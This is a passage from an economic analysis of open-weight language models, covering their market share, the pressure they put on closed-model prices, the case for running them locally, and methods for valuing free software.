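Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled between 0.3% and 1.1% of the market in 2025. *State of AI*, a study by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, puts the platform's traffic in late 2025 at more than 1 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion a day that October. Lisk (2026), a study of how OpenRouter's customers switch between models, limits its conclusions to OpenRouter because the platform handles such a small share of the market.

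OpenRouter's customers are a small and unusual sample, because they chose a service whose main attraction is that it makes switching easy. Nagle and Yue argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since other buyers are probably even less willing to try open models. That is a reasonable argument about how many buyers use open models, but the others' potential savings also depend on which closed models they use and what they pay. Demirer and colleagues found that programming made up nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter, and that customers tended to be young technology companies. Programmers pay for strong models, while translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, and a buyer already paying that little has much less to save. Large companies may also have negotiated discounts from list prices.

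Demirer and colleagues checked some of their findings against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, whose customers tend to be larger and more established. In a typical month, more than half of those companies used only one model, and most of the others sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. This is consistent with high switching costs, but equally consistent with companies having tried several models and settled on the one that suited them.

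OpenRouter has no record of people running open models on their own machines, so its data understates how popular open models are and leaves out some of the savings already made. This probably has little effect on the estimate of possible savings, which is based on the bills of people using closed models.

Some of the researchers work for organizations with an interest in the answer. Nagle is affiliated with MIT and with the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, on the foundation's website, he presented the study as having "major implications for the Linux Foundation community". The paper's first page lists the affiliation, and Nagle and Yue also published the reverse exercise and the slower growth curves, both of which make open models look less valuable. The other 2025 paper has four authors, two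 of whom work at Microsoft and one of whom is affiliated with Amazon. Both companies sell access to open and closed models. The two groups have different interests, so their agreement on the price gap is reassuring, but they relied on the same platform and would share any error in its data.

### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Buyers have changed their habits since these studies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the platform's weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Open models now process most of that traffic. In the week ending November 22, the leading Chinese models, which are mostly open-weight, processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Open models from other countries add to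 that share. One cheap model accounts for much of the volume. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, about six times as many as the next model, even after a 28% drop from the week before.

Token counts exaggerate the change because AI agents now produce most of the traffic. An agent works in many steps and often resends all its earlier instructions and results to the model at each one. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's annual report, puts the average at about 86,200 tokens for agent requests and 3,500 for requests from people. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 54% of spending.

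The same summary breaks down the fall in OpenRouter's average price, from $0.88 per million paid tokens in early January to $0.14 in late November. Customers moving to cheaper open-weight models explain 28% of the fall. Another 33% came from caching, which lets customers pay less for input the model has already processed, and 16% came from a rising share of input tokens, which cost less than output tokens. Crediting open models with the whole fall would therefore overstate their direct effect more than threefold. Buyers also used much of the benefit to buy more, since their total spending rose 8.4-fold over the same period.

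Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports how spending splits between open and closed models on a similar service that the cloud company runs. Open-weight models handled 36% of the service's tokens in July 2026, up from 11% in April. Their share of spending was 8.6% in July and had stayed below 4% until then. Vercel values all use at list prices and counts only four open-weight developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so the true open share is probably somewhat higher.

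*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens on Vercel rose to 56% in August. This rapid change suggests that some of the earlier reluctance was temporary. Among teams that ran more than 10 million tokens on Vercel in both June and July, three in five moved at least a quarter of their use between models. Where switching takes one line of code, as it does on Vercel, a better offer can evidently win customers quickly. But the available models had also improved, so the change does not prove that buyers in 2025 were wrong to stay with closed ones.

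Most spending still goes to closed models. Anthropic received 65% of July's spending on Vercel for 30% of the tokens. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the volume, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Vercel concludes that customers first decide how capable a model a task needs, then look for a low price among models at that level. If so, comparing DeepSeek's price with that of Anthropic's best model is a poor way to estimate what a programmer could save. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, the open models that customers began using for demanding work that summer, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

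Among low-priced models, savings depend on which closed model the buyer would otherwise use. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about a sixteenth of Vercel's average price per token, and OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost about a sixth. A customer who could use either would pay roughly 2.7 times as much for the OpenAI model, so choosing DeepSeek would save a large percentage of a small bill.

Open models saved buyers on Vercel about 2 to 7% of total spending in July 2026 if their users would otherwise have paid 25 to 85% more for closed models, as in Nagle and Yue's reverse exercise. If those users had instead bought the same volume at frontier prices, which Vercel puts at about seven times the open-weight rate, total spending would have been about 50% higher. Few of them would have bought that much at those prices, so the 2 to 7% range is the better guide to the direct saving, assuming closed models would have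 been just as cheap without open competitors.

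## Estimate the effect on competition and on closed models' prices

An open-weight model can save money even for people who never use it, if it makes closed models cheaper. Estimates of what buyers save by switching leave out this gain, which could easily be larger. Closed models received about 91% of spending on Vercel in July 2026. If open models were keeping closed prices 10% lower than they would otherwise have been, customers who stayed with closed models were saving about 10% of total spending, compared with a direct saving of 2 to 7% from switching. Nearly all of that 10% saving would be a transfer from the labs. The 10% price effect is only an illustration, and the true figure is hard to establish because closed prices also fall for other reasons.

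### Many hosts selling one model

Sixteen inference providers sold the open model DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter in 2025, and two sold the closed model GPT-5. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 providers there early that year and 90 by the end. Some open models had more than 20 providers each. Providers of the same model sell nearly the same product, so they compete on price, speed and reliability, and some offer limited free use of popular models.

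Who controls the terms of sale matters more than how many companies sell a model. Customers can buy Claude models from several large cloud companies as well as from Anthropic, but none of those companies can sell Claude without Anthropic's agreement. A host that sells an open model under a permissive license can cut its price without asking anyone. Demirer and colleagues observe that this difference tends to make closed models' prices higher and more stable.

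Competition among hosts sets the price a closed lab's customer would pay after switching to an open model. It also makes that price fairly dependable, because the model's developer cannot raise it alone.

### The threat of switching

A buyer will stay with a closed model as long as

closed price ≤ open price + extra value of the closed model + cost of switching,

with everything measured per unit of use. Suppose the open model costs $2, the closed one does work worth $5 more, and switching costs the equivalent of $1. The lab can then charge up to $8. If a new open model narrows the difference in value to $3, the limit falls to $6, and a lab charging $8 has to cut its price or lose the customer. But if competition from another closed lab had already brought the price down to $5, the new open model changes nothing.

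*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has "anchored" the price of model access in China since early 2025, even for customers who never moved to it. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares this to the theory of contestable markets, in which the possibility of competition keeps a monopolist's prices down. Alderson concedes that the theory assumes a competitor can enter at almost no unrecoverable cost, which is far from true of frontier training. The theory applies much better to customers switching models than to developers building rival ones.

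The threat is weaker when customers face higher switching costs, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* warns that these can grow even while token prices fall. Demirer and colleagues also found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mostly took customers from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other developers. If customers see Claude as a different product, a cheap alternative puts less pressure on its price.

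### Three buyers in the Toulouse model

A lab would like to charge each customer what the model is worth to them, but it does not know that value, so it can offer several plans and let each customer choose. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) works out the most profitable set of plans, first for a lab without competitors and then for one facing a group of open-source rivals.

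Their main simplification is to sum up each buyer in a single number. An earlier version, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, gives the formula for a buyer who has s tasks and places the same value w on each:

index = w × s^(1 − α − β),

where α and β describe how strongly results improve with more input and output tokens. If both are one quarter, the index is w times the square root of s. A buyer with 100 tasks valued at 1 each then has the same index as a buyer with 4 tasks valued at 5 each. If the lab supplied tokens efficiently, the two would use the same total amount.

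According to *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Smolin, when open rivals arrive, low-value users take the open model and high-value users stay with the premium one. Users in between are tempted to leave or split their work between the two, so the lab's best response is to lower prices for them.

In a simplified example, a lab offers two closed plans to three buyers. The standard plan costs the lab $4 a month per buyer to run, and the premium plan costs $10. The low-value buyer would pay up to $8 for the standard plan, and the middle buyer would pay up to $30. The high-value buyer would pay $100 for the premium plan and has no use for anything weaker. Without open models, the lab charges $30 for the standard plan, because it earns $26 from the middle buyer at that price and would earn only $8 in total if it charged both buyers $8. It charges $100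 for the premium plan.

Hosts then offer an open model at $4, their cost of running it. It is worth $7 to the low-value buyer and $20 to the middle buyer. The middle buyer could gain $16 by switching to it, so the lab has to cut the standard price to $14 to match that gain.

| | Before | After | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value buyer | Buys nothing | Open model at $4 | $3 |
| Middle buyer | Standard plan at $30 | Standard plan at $14 | $16 |
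| High-value buyer | Premium plan at $100 | Premium plan at $100 | $0 |
| Lab's gross profit | $116 | $100 | |

The open model's total sales are $4, yet it saves $16 for a buyer who never uses it. An analyst who looked only at the open model's customers would miss most of the benefit to buyers. But the lab loses that $16, so society gains only the $3.

The high-value buyer gains nothing because weaker models are useless for its work. If this buyer valued weaker models as much as the middle buyer does, the lab would have to cut the premium price to $84 as well. One reason some buyers have no such alternative is the time people spend dealing with failures. Including that time, PitchBook (2026), an investment-research firm, estimates that a typical business task cost about $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $5.83 with the cheapest model.

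Labs also may not have been charging as much as they could. TSE notes that they sell API access at a flat price per token, with no subscription fees or volume discounts, and interprets this as putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, open models had less excess profit to compete away. The price of GPT-4-level performance also fell by around 90% in the 16 months after GPT-4's release, well before DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025.

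### When the developer chooses how open to be

The Toulouse model takes the open rival as given. In Xu and colleagues' two-period model of the openness trap, the incumbent developer chooses its own level of openness as well as a high or low license fee. Its customer, a company building an application, decides how much effort to put into adapting the AI model. In the second period, a rival offers another AI model at the low fee.

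Openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt but also helps the customer move to the rival, while experience with the incumbent's model favors staying. The customer stays if

k × Q₁ ≥ η₁,

where k is the strength of this learning, Q₁ is the first-period effort and η₁ is the incumbent's openness. In the range that Xu and colleagues study, the incumbent can keep the customer in the second period only by matching the low fee. The rival's arrival therefore lowers the price even when the customer stays.

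The incumbent has three strategies. In "Harvest", it is fully open, charges the high fee and lets the customer leave. In "Defend", it charges the high fee but restricts openness to keep the customer. In "Dominate", it charges the low fee to keep the customer, so it can be more open than in "Defend".

In Xu and colleagues' illustrative example, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and k can be at most 0.267. By their formulas, Harvest is the best strategy for k up to 0.192, Defend from there up to 0.237, and Dominate above that. A law requiring full openness changes nothing under Harvest, since the developer is already fully open. Under Defend it helps a good deal, raising the customer's effort by 84% in both periods when k is 0.21.

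The openness trap can arise only under Dominate, where the law leads the developer to switch to the high fee. When k is 0.26, society loses 13.0 in the first period and gains 8.4 in the second, a net loss of about 3% of the total. In this case the developer had already chosen 94% of full openness, and the law's requirement of the last 6% sets off a fivefold price increase. A requirement slightly short of full openness could avoid the harm.

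Xu and colleagues hold model quality fixed, so their results apply to rivals of similar capability. They add that a full assessment would include compliance costs and safety benefits. In an extension, they find that the harm can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with the rival's model.

Their economic model also has no independent hosts. Only the incumbent sells access to its AI model, so it can be fully open and still charge five times the low fee. If it published its weights under a permissive license, hosts could undercut it. The harmful case therefore applies more to documentation and tools, or to licenses that keep hosts out, than to models like DeepSeek's.

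Qiu and colleagues leave out competition between developers. They model a developer bargaining with a single specialist company over how to split the revenue from an improved AI model. The pressure to open the AI model comes from a legal penalty. Opening it makes the specialist's work cheaper, but the developer gives up its share of revenue in exchange for a better reputation.

Suppose the developer's revenue share and the reputational gain are both one half, and running costs are one tenth. A weak model of quality 0.2 then earns its developer 0.125 if fully open and about 0.08 if almost closed, so the developer would open it even without a law. A strong model of quality 1 earns about 0.4 if almost closed and loses 0.275 if fully open. A law requiring full openness would need a penalty above 0.4 to change the developer's behaviour, and the developer would then withdraw the model. If the law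 required only 0.1 openness on a scale from 0 to 1, the developer could comply and still earn 0.32, so a penalty of about 0.08 would be enough.

Xu and colleagues' paper is more useful for estimating prices, because Qiu and colleagues' paper doesn't include a rival that customers could switch to. Neither paper can show whether openness reduces frontier research, because both start with an AI model that already exists.

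### Price cuts in 2026

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut many of their prices sharply. The table gives their input and output prices in dollars per million tokens, from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

| Model line | Early summer | Late September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 |
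| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| Anthropic Fable | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |

The biggest price cuts came on the cheaper models, where open competition is strongest, while Anthropic's top price stayed the same, roughly as the Toulouse model predicts. But Anthropic also cut the price of cached input for Fable, the most expensive model, from $1 to $0.25. Woolf estimates that this lowered the cost of using Fable for agents by 70 to 75%, on the basis that cached input makes up 96 to 99% of what they use. If that share refers to tokens rather than dollars, the saving is smaller. For an agent whose tokens are 97% cached input, 2% new input and 1% output, it is about 44%, which is still a large cut for heavy users.

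Earlier evidence was mixed. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) noted that OpenAI cut its flagship price by 80% within about five months after DeepSeek released R1, which had undercut OpenAI's o1 by more than 90% on output. But *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, May 2026) found that flagship prices had begun to rise again after years of decline, even though open models were improving. OpenAI's best model also became more expensive during the summer's price war, because the new GPT-6 Astra cost $10 for input and $50 for output, well above Sol.

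List prices leave out some discounts. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek cut prices 75%. The 100x problem remains* mentions an OpenAI proposal to give $2 million to every company in the startup program Y Combinator. If labs give such support as credit for their models, the startups pay far less than the list price. We can't tell from one proposal how common such offers are or whether open models prompted them.

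### Separating competition from falling costs

Labs would have cut some prices even without competition, because their models became cheaper to run. The best test came on July 30, 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%, but left Sol's unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presented the cuts as passing on efficiency gains. The company had used Sol to rewrite the software that runs its models, which lowered serving costs by 20%, and to improve how the models generate tokens, which raised efficiency by more than 15%.

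If those two gains compound, costs fell by about 30%. Passing on the full saving would have lowered Luna's input price from $1 to about $0.70, but OpenAI set it at $0.20. That leaves up to $0.50 of the $0.80 cut unexplained. The unexplained amount could be smaller, because OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) also reports a dramatic saving from better distribution of work across machines, but gives no figure.

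The difference between the three models is more informative, because improvements to shared software should lower costs for all of them, yet one price fell by 80% and another did not change. Woolf notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) also described pressure from Chinese rivals such as GLM-5.2 and from businesses worried about their AI bills. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI could afford the cut because of efficiency gains and chose its size in response to competition.

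Some of that competition came from closed models. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that Google released three efficient models that July, SpaceXAI sold Grok 4.5 at Luna's original price, and Meta priced its closed Muse Spark 1.1 aggressively. Anthropic and OpenAI were also responding to each other. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they announced cheaper models on the same day in September, with Anthropic saying that Opus 5.5 needed less computing than its predecessor and OpenAI again crediting efficiency.

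*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) makes the stronger claim that each major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors. It also reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly from the level of two equal firms to that of five. But the timing of price cuts is weak evidence by itself that open releases cause them, because labs now change their prices so often that a cut will follow almost any release within a few weeks.

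Open models could reasonably account for between zero and about $0.50 of the July cut to Luna's original $1 price. The upper estimate assumes that closed rivals had no influence and that OpenAI's published figures cover all its savings. This range doesn't apply to the whole market, because Luna is the kind of model that open alternatives replace most easily.

### Whether the pressure will last

Open models can hold prices down only while developers keep releasing good ones. Alderson argues that this supply is shrinking. Meta did not publish the weights of its first Muse Spark models, and Alibaba has released more of its models first, or only, through its own service. Mistral has put varying conditions on commercial use. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.6 requires very large users to display the model's name. But DeepSeek made its terms more permissive.

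Some supply has since returned. *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, three days after releasing a stronger closed model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that the American startup Thinking Machines debuted with an open-weight model and that Nvidia was expanding its range of open models. These companies have different reasons for publishing, so they are less likely to all stop at once. Nvidia expects open models to increase demand for its chips. According to Patience, Meta makes no money directly from either of its new models. Its openness therefore depends on a strategy it has already changed twice.

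An open developer can also raise its prices, as DeepSeek did in 2026. It announced a permanent 75% discount on its V4 model in May and a surcharge for busy hours in June, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that in August the price of a million tokens rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak times and $0.66 at others. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time, according to *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (TechNode, 2026). A customer using the service evenly around the clock would pay about three times as much as before. Most American customers would pay the off-peak price during their working day, which is still more than double the old price.

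The old price of $0.28 matches what Woolf lists for output from DeepSeek V4 Flash. If the new prices apply to the same model, OpenAI's further price cut in September made Luna cheaper per output token than DeepSeek's own service, at $0.50 against $0.66 off-peak. DeepSeek's price can hardly have forced that cut, but other hosts could have forced it by selling the same DeepSeek model for less.

Published weights also remain available if a developer stops releasing new ones. If all open releases stopped, today's open models would still limit what labs could charge for today's tasks. But they would do less and less to limit the price of new abilities, and a lab that pulled far enough ahead could charge more for them.

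### Whether free models keep newcomers out

Low prices now could reduce competition later. A company deciding whether to build a new model needs to expect to recover its development costs, which is hard if a rival gives away an equally good one. Large firms with other income and firms with state support can afford to give models away for years. PitchBook argues that Meta priced Muse Spark near or below cost to turn AI models into a commodity, which it can afford because it earns its money from advertising. Muse Spark was closed at the time, so subsidized prices can cause this problem even without open weights. Publishing weights pushes prices down further, because hosts then compete on running costs alone.

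New companies have kept entering the market so far. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Most of the new ones published open models, while the number of closed developers hardly changed. This evidence is ambiguous. Some of the 85 only modified other companies' models, which free weights make easier. The flat number of closed developers in a fast-growing market could mean that free models are discouraging them, but the cost of frontier training could explain it just as well.

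Closed developers can keep rivals out too. In another extension of their model, Xu and colleagues let the incumbent commit to a price before the rival decides whether to pay the cost of entering. With their illustrative numbers and a moderate entry cost, the incumbent shuts the rival out, but under a law requiring openness the rival enters and society is better off. Free models most threaten a newcomer that must build its own model and has nothing else to sell. Hosts and application companies benefit from the same free weights, and the number of inference providers on OpenRouter more than tripled in the year that the number of closed developers stayed flat.

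## Estimate the value of wider access and downstream deployment

Some users need the weights themselves, so a cheap closed model is no substitute. They may have data that cannot leave the building, or they may want to retrain the model, run it without a connection or study how it works inside. Estimates of what buyers save on hosted models miss this benefit. For each user it is

(benefit − cost) with the open model − (benefit − cost) with the next best option.

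Without open weights, a user's next best option might be a closed model, an older kind of software, or nothing. An analyst who assumes it is always nothing will attribute the whole benefit of AI to open weights.

### What users would have done otherwise

Hospitals are the best-documented case of running models locally to protect private data. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* describes a German university hospital that ran a model on its own servers for 322 users. The hospital had ruled out ChatGPT and similar cloud services because many train on what users type, which would expose patient records. Of 91 users surveyed, 64 rated the system's reliability and speed moderately or extremely high. In Britain, *Extracting epilepsy‐related information from unstructured clinic letters using large language models* excluded any closed model that needed an internet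 connection, citing privacy law, and ran small Llama and Mistral models locally.

Both teams might otherwise have done without a language model, but that is less certain now. Mozilla lists privacy certifications and promises not to retain data among the areas where closed services still lead, because those services include them as standard. Hospitals can also remove names and other identifying details before sending records out. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* reports doing this to use GPT-4o and Gemini, but warns that some risk of exposure remains.

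Suppose the German system saved each of its 322 users two hours a month, worth €50 an hour, and cost €200,000 a year to run. The time saved would be worth about €386,000 a year, for a net benefit of about €186,000. All of that would count as a benefit of open weights if the hospital had no other lawful option. If a closed service with suitable guarantees could have saved the same time for €220,000 a year, only the €20,000 difference in cost would count.

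*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* cites a study in which Auberville and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B to recommend cancer treatments, meaning they trained it further on examples of that task. The model is small enough for a single graphics card, and its recommendations matched those of a panel of specialists up to 79% of the time. Without the weights, the researchers could have given a general model written instructions and examples, or used a closed developer's customization service where one existed. With any of these methods, a specialist would have to check the recommendations.

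Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, gives two examples of small-language and offline use in the introduction to Mozilla's report. In one, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its speakers would otherwise have had to wait for a large company to take an interest. But the broadcaster's license keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so the project is as much about local control as about openness. The project counts as a benefit of open weights only if the broadcaster started from a published model instead of training its own.

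In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis even without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Otherwise they would have to find a connection or an expert, or guess. A company could also build an offline app with a closed model, but published weights let a local group build one without waiting for a company to see a market.

Academic study of a model's internals depends most clearly on the weights. Researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, and these tools don't work on a model that only returns text. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that frontier labs should have to release small versions of their models, counts more than 60 studies that used Llama derivatives for this or other safety research. Some of the resulting methods later carried over to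 closed models, so the labs benefited too. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds that many ordinary experiments rest on assumptions that researchers can check only with open weights. Without Llama, academics could have studied models built for research, such as Pythia, or joined a lab.

### Most of these uses need only small models

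Few of these users need a model near the frontier. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) extracted every model used in 74,029 language research papers published since 2018. The median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 1 billion parameters, according to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which covers all the sciences and includes models for images and biology.

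The open models that provide most of these benefits are mostly not the ones taking sales from frontier labs, which matters a great deal for the comparison with lost research. Restricting only the largest open models would not affect the epilepsy clinic, the cassava farmers, or most academic work as scientists do it now.

Scientists might do better work with larger models. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using a model ten times as large received about 1.2 times as many citations, after allowing for field and year. But well-funded teams can afford larger models and would probably be cited more anyway, so the difference is at best weak evidence of how much science loses when researchers use small models.

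It is also unclear how much open weights help poorer countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that without open weights, communities in low-resource regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits. In language research, however, Dong and colleagues found that richer countries use open-weight models more. A 10-percentage-point higher share of papers using them was associated with a 20 to 33% higher GDP per person, depending on the year. Use of closed models was less closely related to wealth, probably because paying for an API requires no local hardware.

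### When running a model yourself pays

A company that could use a host may still want to run an open model on its own machines. The volume at which this starts to pay is

break-even tokens per month = monthly cost of running the model ÷ hosted price per token.

Suppose a company rents a server with eight AI chips for $15,000 a month and spends another $10,000 a month on engineers to maintain it. At full load, the server processes 20,000 tokens a second, or about 53 billion a month. These are illustrative round numbers, and real ones vary widely with the model and hardware. Apart from the $1 row, the hosted prices below are the developers' list prices from autumn 2026. These list prices assume nine input tokens for every output token and no discounts for cached input.

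| Hosted alternative | Price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Share of the server's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 | $2.80 | 8.9 billion tokens | 17% |
| A host charging $1 | $1.00 | 25 billion tokens | 48% |
| OpenAI's Luna | $0.14 | 179 billion tokens | 340% |

If an open model can replace Sonnet 5.5, the company breaks even at 8.9 billion tokens a month, or about 100,000 agent requests of the average size on OpenRouter. That is a lot for a small company but not for a large software firm. Against Luna, the company can never break even, because one server would have to do the work of more than three to justify its cost. Adding servers does not help, because even with no extra engineers, each one costs $15,000 for 53 billion tokens, or about $0.29 per million, which is twice Luna's price.

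OpenRouter's customers also paid about fourteen cents on average in late November. Hosts can charge so little partly because they combine many customers' requests and keep their machines busy, while a company's own server sits idle at night. So a company that wants to leave Sonnet to save money will usually save more with a hosted open model than with its own server. The main reason for a company to run its own server is control over the data or the model.

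The companies interviewed in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) were mostly still experimenting. The technology chief of Tanium, a security software company, described early decisions about which model to use, how to host it and where to start. The company also has to test each model and check its source for malware. Iz Beltagy of Ai2 said the most interested businesses are those in regulated industries and those with enough traffic for costs to matter. The head of Smartsheet, which mostly uses closed models, said most software vendors probably see open models as a hedge against changes in frontier prices. Such a hedge has some value even if the company never switches, and usage data cannot measure that value.

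### What the Mozilla and SlashData survey measured

The main survey of these users is *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, which the research firm SlashData conducted with Mozilla in May 2026. The firms questioned 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI features to applications, asking which kinds of model the developers used and whether they had reached a pilot or production. Of these developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

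Among developers using open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Multiplying these shares by the adoption figures shows that about 40% of all the developers ran an open model in production and about 45% ran a closed one. Closed models were therefore slightly ahead in production, even though more developers had tried open ones.

The production rate for closed models rose with company size, from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that the obstacle for open models is a lack of good tools for hosting, updating and maintaining them, rather than a lack of money or expertise, which large companies have.

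The obstacles that developers named partly support this. The most common was high infrastructure or computing costs (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and difficulty of deployment (23%). Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. But Mozilla found that developers who had given up on open models were no more likely to name cost than those still using them, and more likely to name operational problems.

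Performance could still be a cause of the gap, even though concern about it was low. A developer may find an open model good enough but still put a closed one into production because it performs better. Half the developers used both open and closed models, so some were probably testing them side by side.

Mozilla has an interest in the result because it campaigns for open models and urges companies to be "owners, not renters". In Krikorian (2026), *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, its technology chief explains why it signed an open letter that July against restricting open models too tightly. But Mozilla reported the production gap prominently, even though it reflects poorly on open models. A greater risk than Mozilla's possible bias is that readers take the 79% as a measure of value.

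In the 79% figure, a student's weekend project counts as much as a bank's fraud detection system. The figure also doesn't show what either would have used instead. Counts of models have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues cite more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, but anyone can publish one, and some may have no users.

Surveys that ask whether organizations believe open models are cheaper also don't show how much anyone saved, even if the respondents are right. In Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025), two-thirds of organizations said they believed open-source AI was cheaper to deploy than closed models. Meta commissioned the survey while it was promoting Llama.

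### Three ways to value something free

Economists have three main ways to value a technology that has no price. They can estimate what people would have to spend to recreate it (replacement cost), the most that users would give up to keep it (willingness to pay), or how much more companies or countries produce because they use it.

The best-known estimate of the value of open-source software comes from a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, *The Value of Open Source Software*. According to *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024), the three researchers combined records of the code inside companies' products with scans of nearly nine million websites. For each widely used package, they estimated how many hours programmers would need to rewrite it and what those hours would cost at wages around the world.

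Rewriting every package once would cost about $4.2 billion (range $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion). If every company had to write its own copy of every package it used, the cost would be $8.8 trillion (range $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion), about 2,000 times as much for the same code.

The larger figure, which the paper calls the demand-side value, is still a replacement cost, multiplied by the number of users. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that companies would not write everything themselves, because someone would rebuild the packages and sell them. The original paper's appendix considers that case, with a single firm rebuilding each package and charging for it, and gets $177 million. Whitacre, who then worked for the software company Sentry, thinks this should have been the main result.

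Neither figure measures willingness to pay. No company would pay more for a package than it would cost to write its own, so the $8.8 trillion is at best an upper limit for the packages studied. What companies would actually pay could be far lower, since they would do without many packages or buy something similar. The $177 million is an estimate of what sellers would charge, and many users would have paid more. The two figures differ by a factor of about 50,000, a range too wide to be of much use to an analyst.

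The method works even less well for models. Suppose 10,000 companies use an open-weight model that cost $200 million to develop. If each company trained its own copy, the total cost would be $2 trillion, but none would do that when it could buy access to a closed model. If the closed model cost each company $20,000 a year more, losing the open one would cost them $200 million a year in total, a ten-thousandth of the $2 trillion.

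The cost of replacing the model once is not a good guide to its value either. A software package can stay useful for decades, but another developer may release a better model within months, so rebuilding the old one would be pointless. Software also costs little to run, while users of a free model still have to pay for computing. An analyst has to subtract that cost from the model's value to its users.

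Market prices offer some indirect evidence of willingness to pay. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion in September for Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models. That price reflects what Nvidia expects to gain, including chip sales, but excludes whatever users gain from free models beyond what they pay.

The third method estimates the software's effect on economic output rather than the cost of rebuilding it. Wladawsky-Berger cites a European Commission study that put the economic impact of open-source software in the EU at €65 billion to €95 billion in 2018, when companies there invested about €1 billion in it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses such figures to suggest that open-weight models might bring similar gains, but acknowledges that few studies have measured them. Cause and effect are hard to separate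 in output estimates, because growing economies also write and use more software. The estimates also include the benefits of software that companies would have bought if it were not free.

A company's own results can also be a misleading measure of the value to society. Impink and Langburd Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, compared similar software startups and found that those using generative AI in open product development raised about 15% less funding. The gap was larger in markets where many competitors did the same. But startups aiming at broad markets raised about 30% more if they adopted a tool within six months of its release. Investors may be reluctant to fund an advantage that any competitor can copy. If so, customers could still be getting better or cheaper products, and an analyst looking only at the startups' funding would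 count a gain to society as a loss.

### Research built on open models

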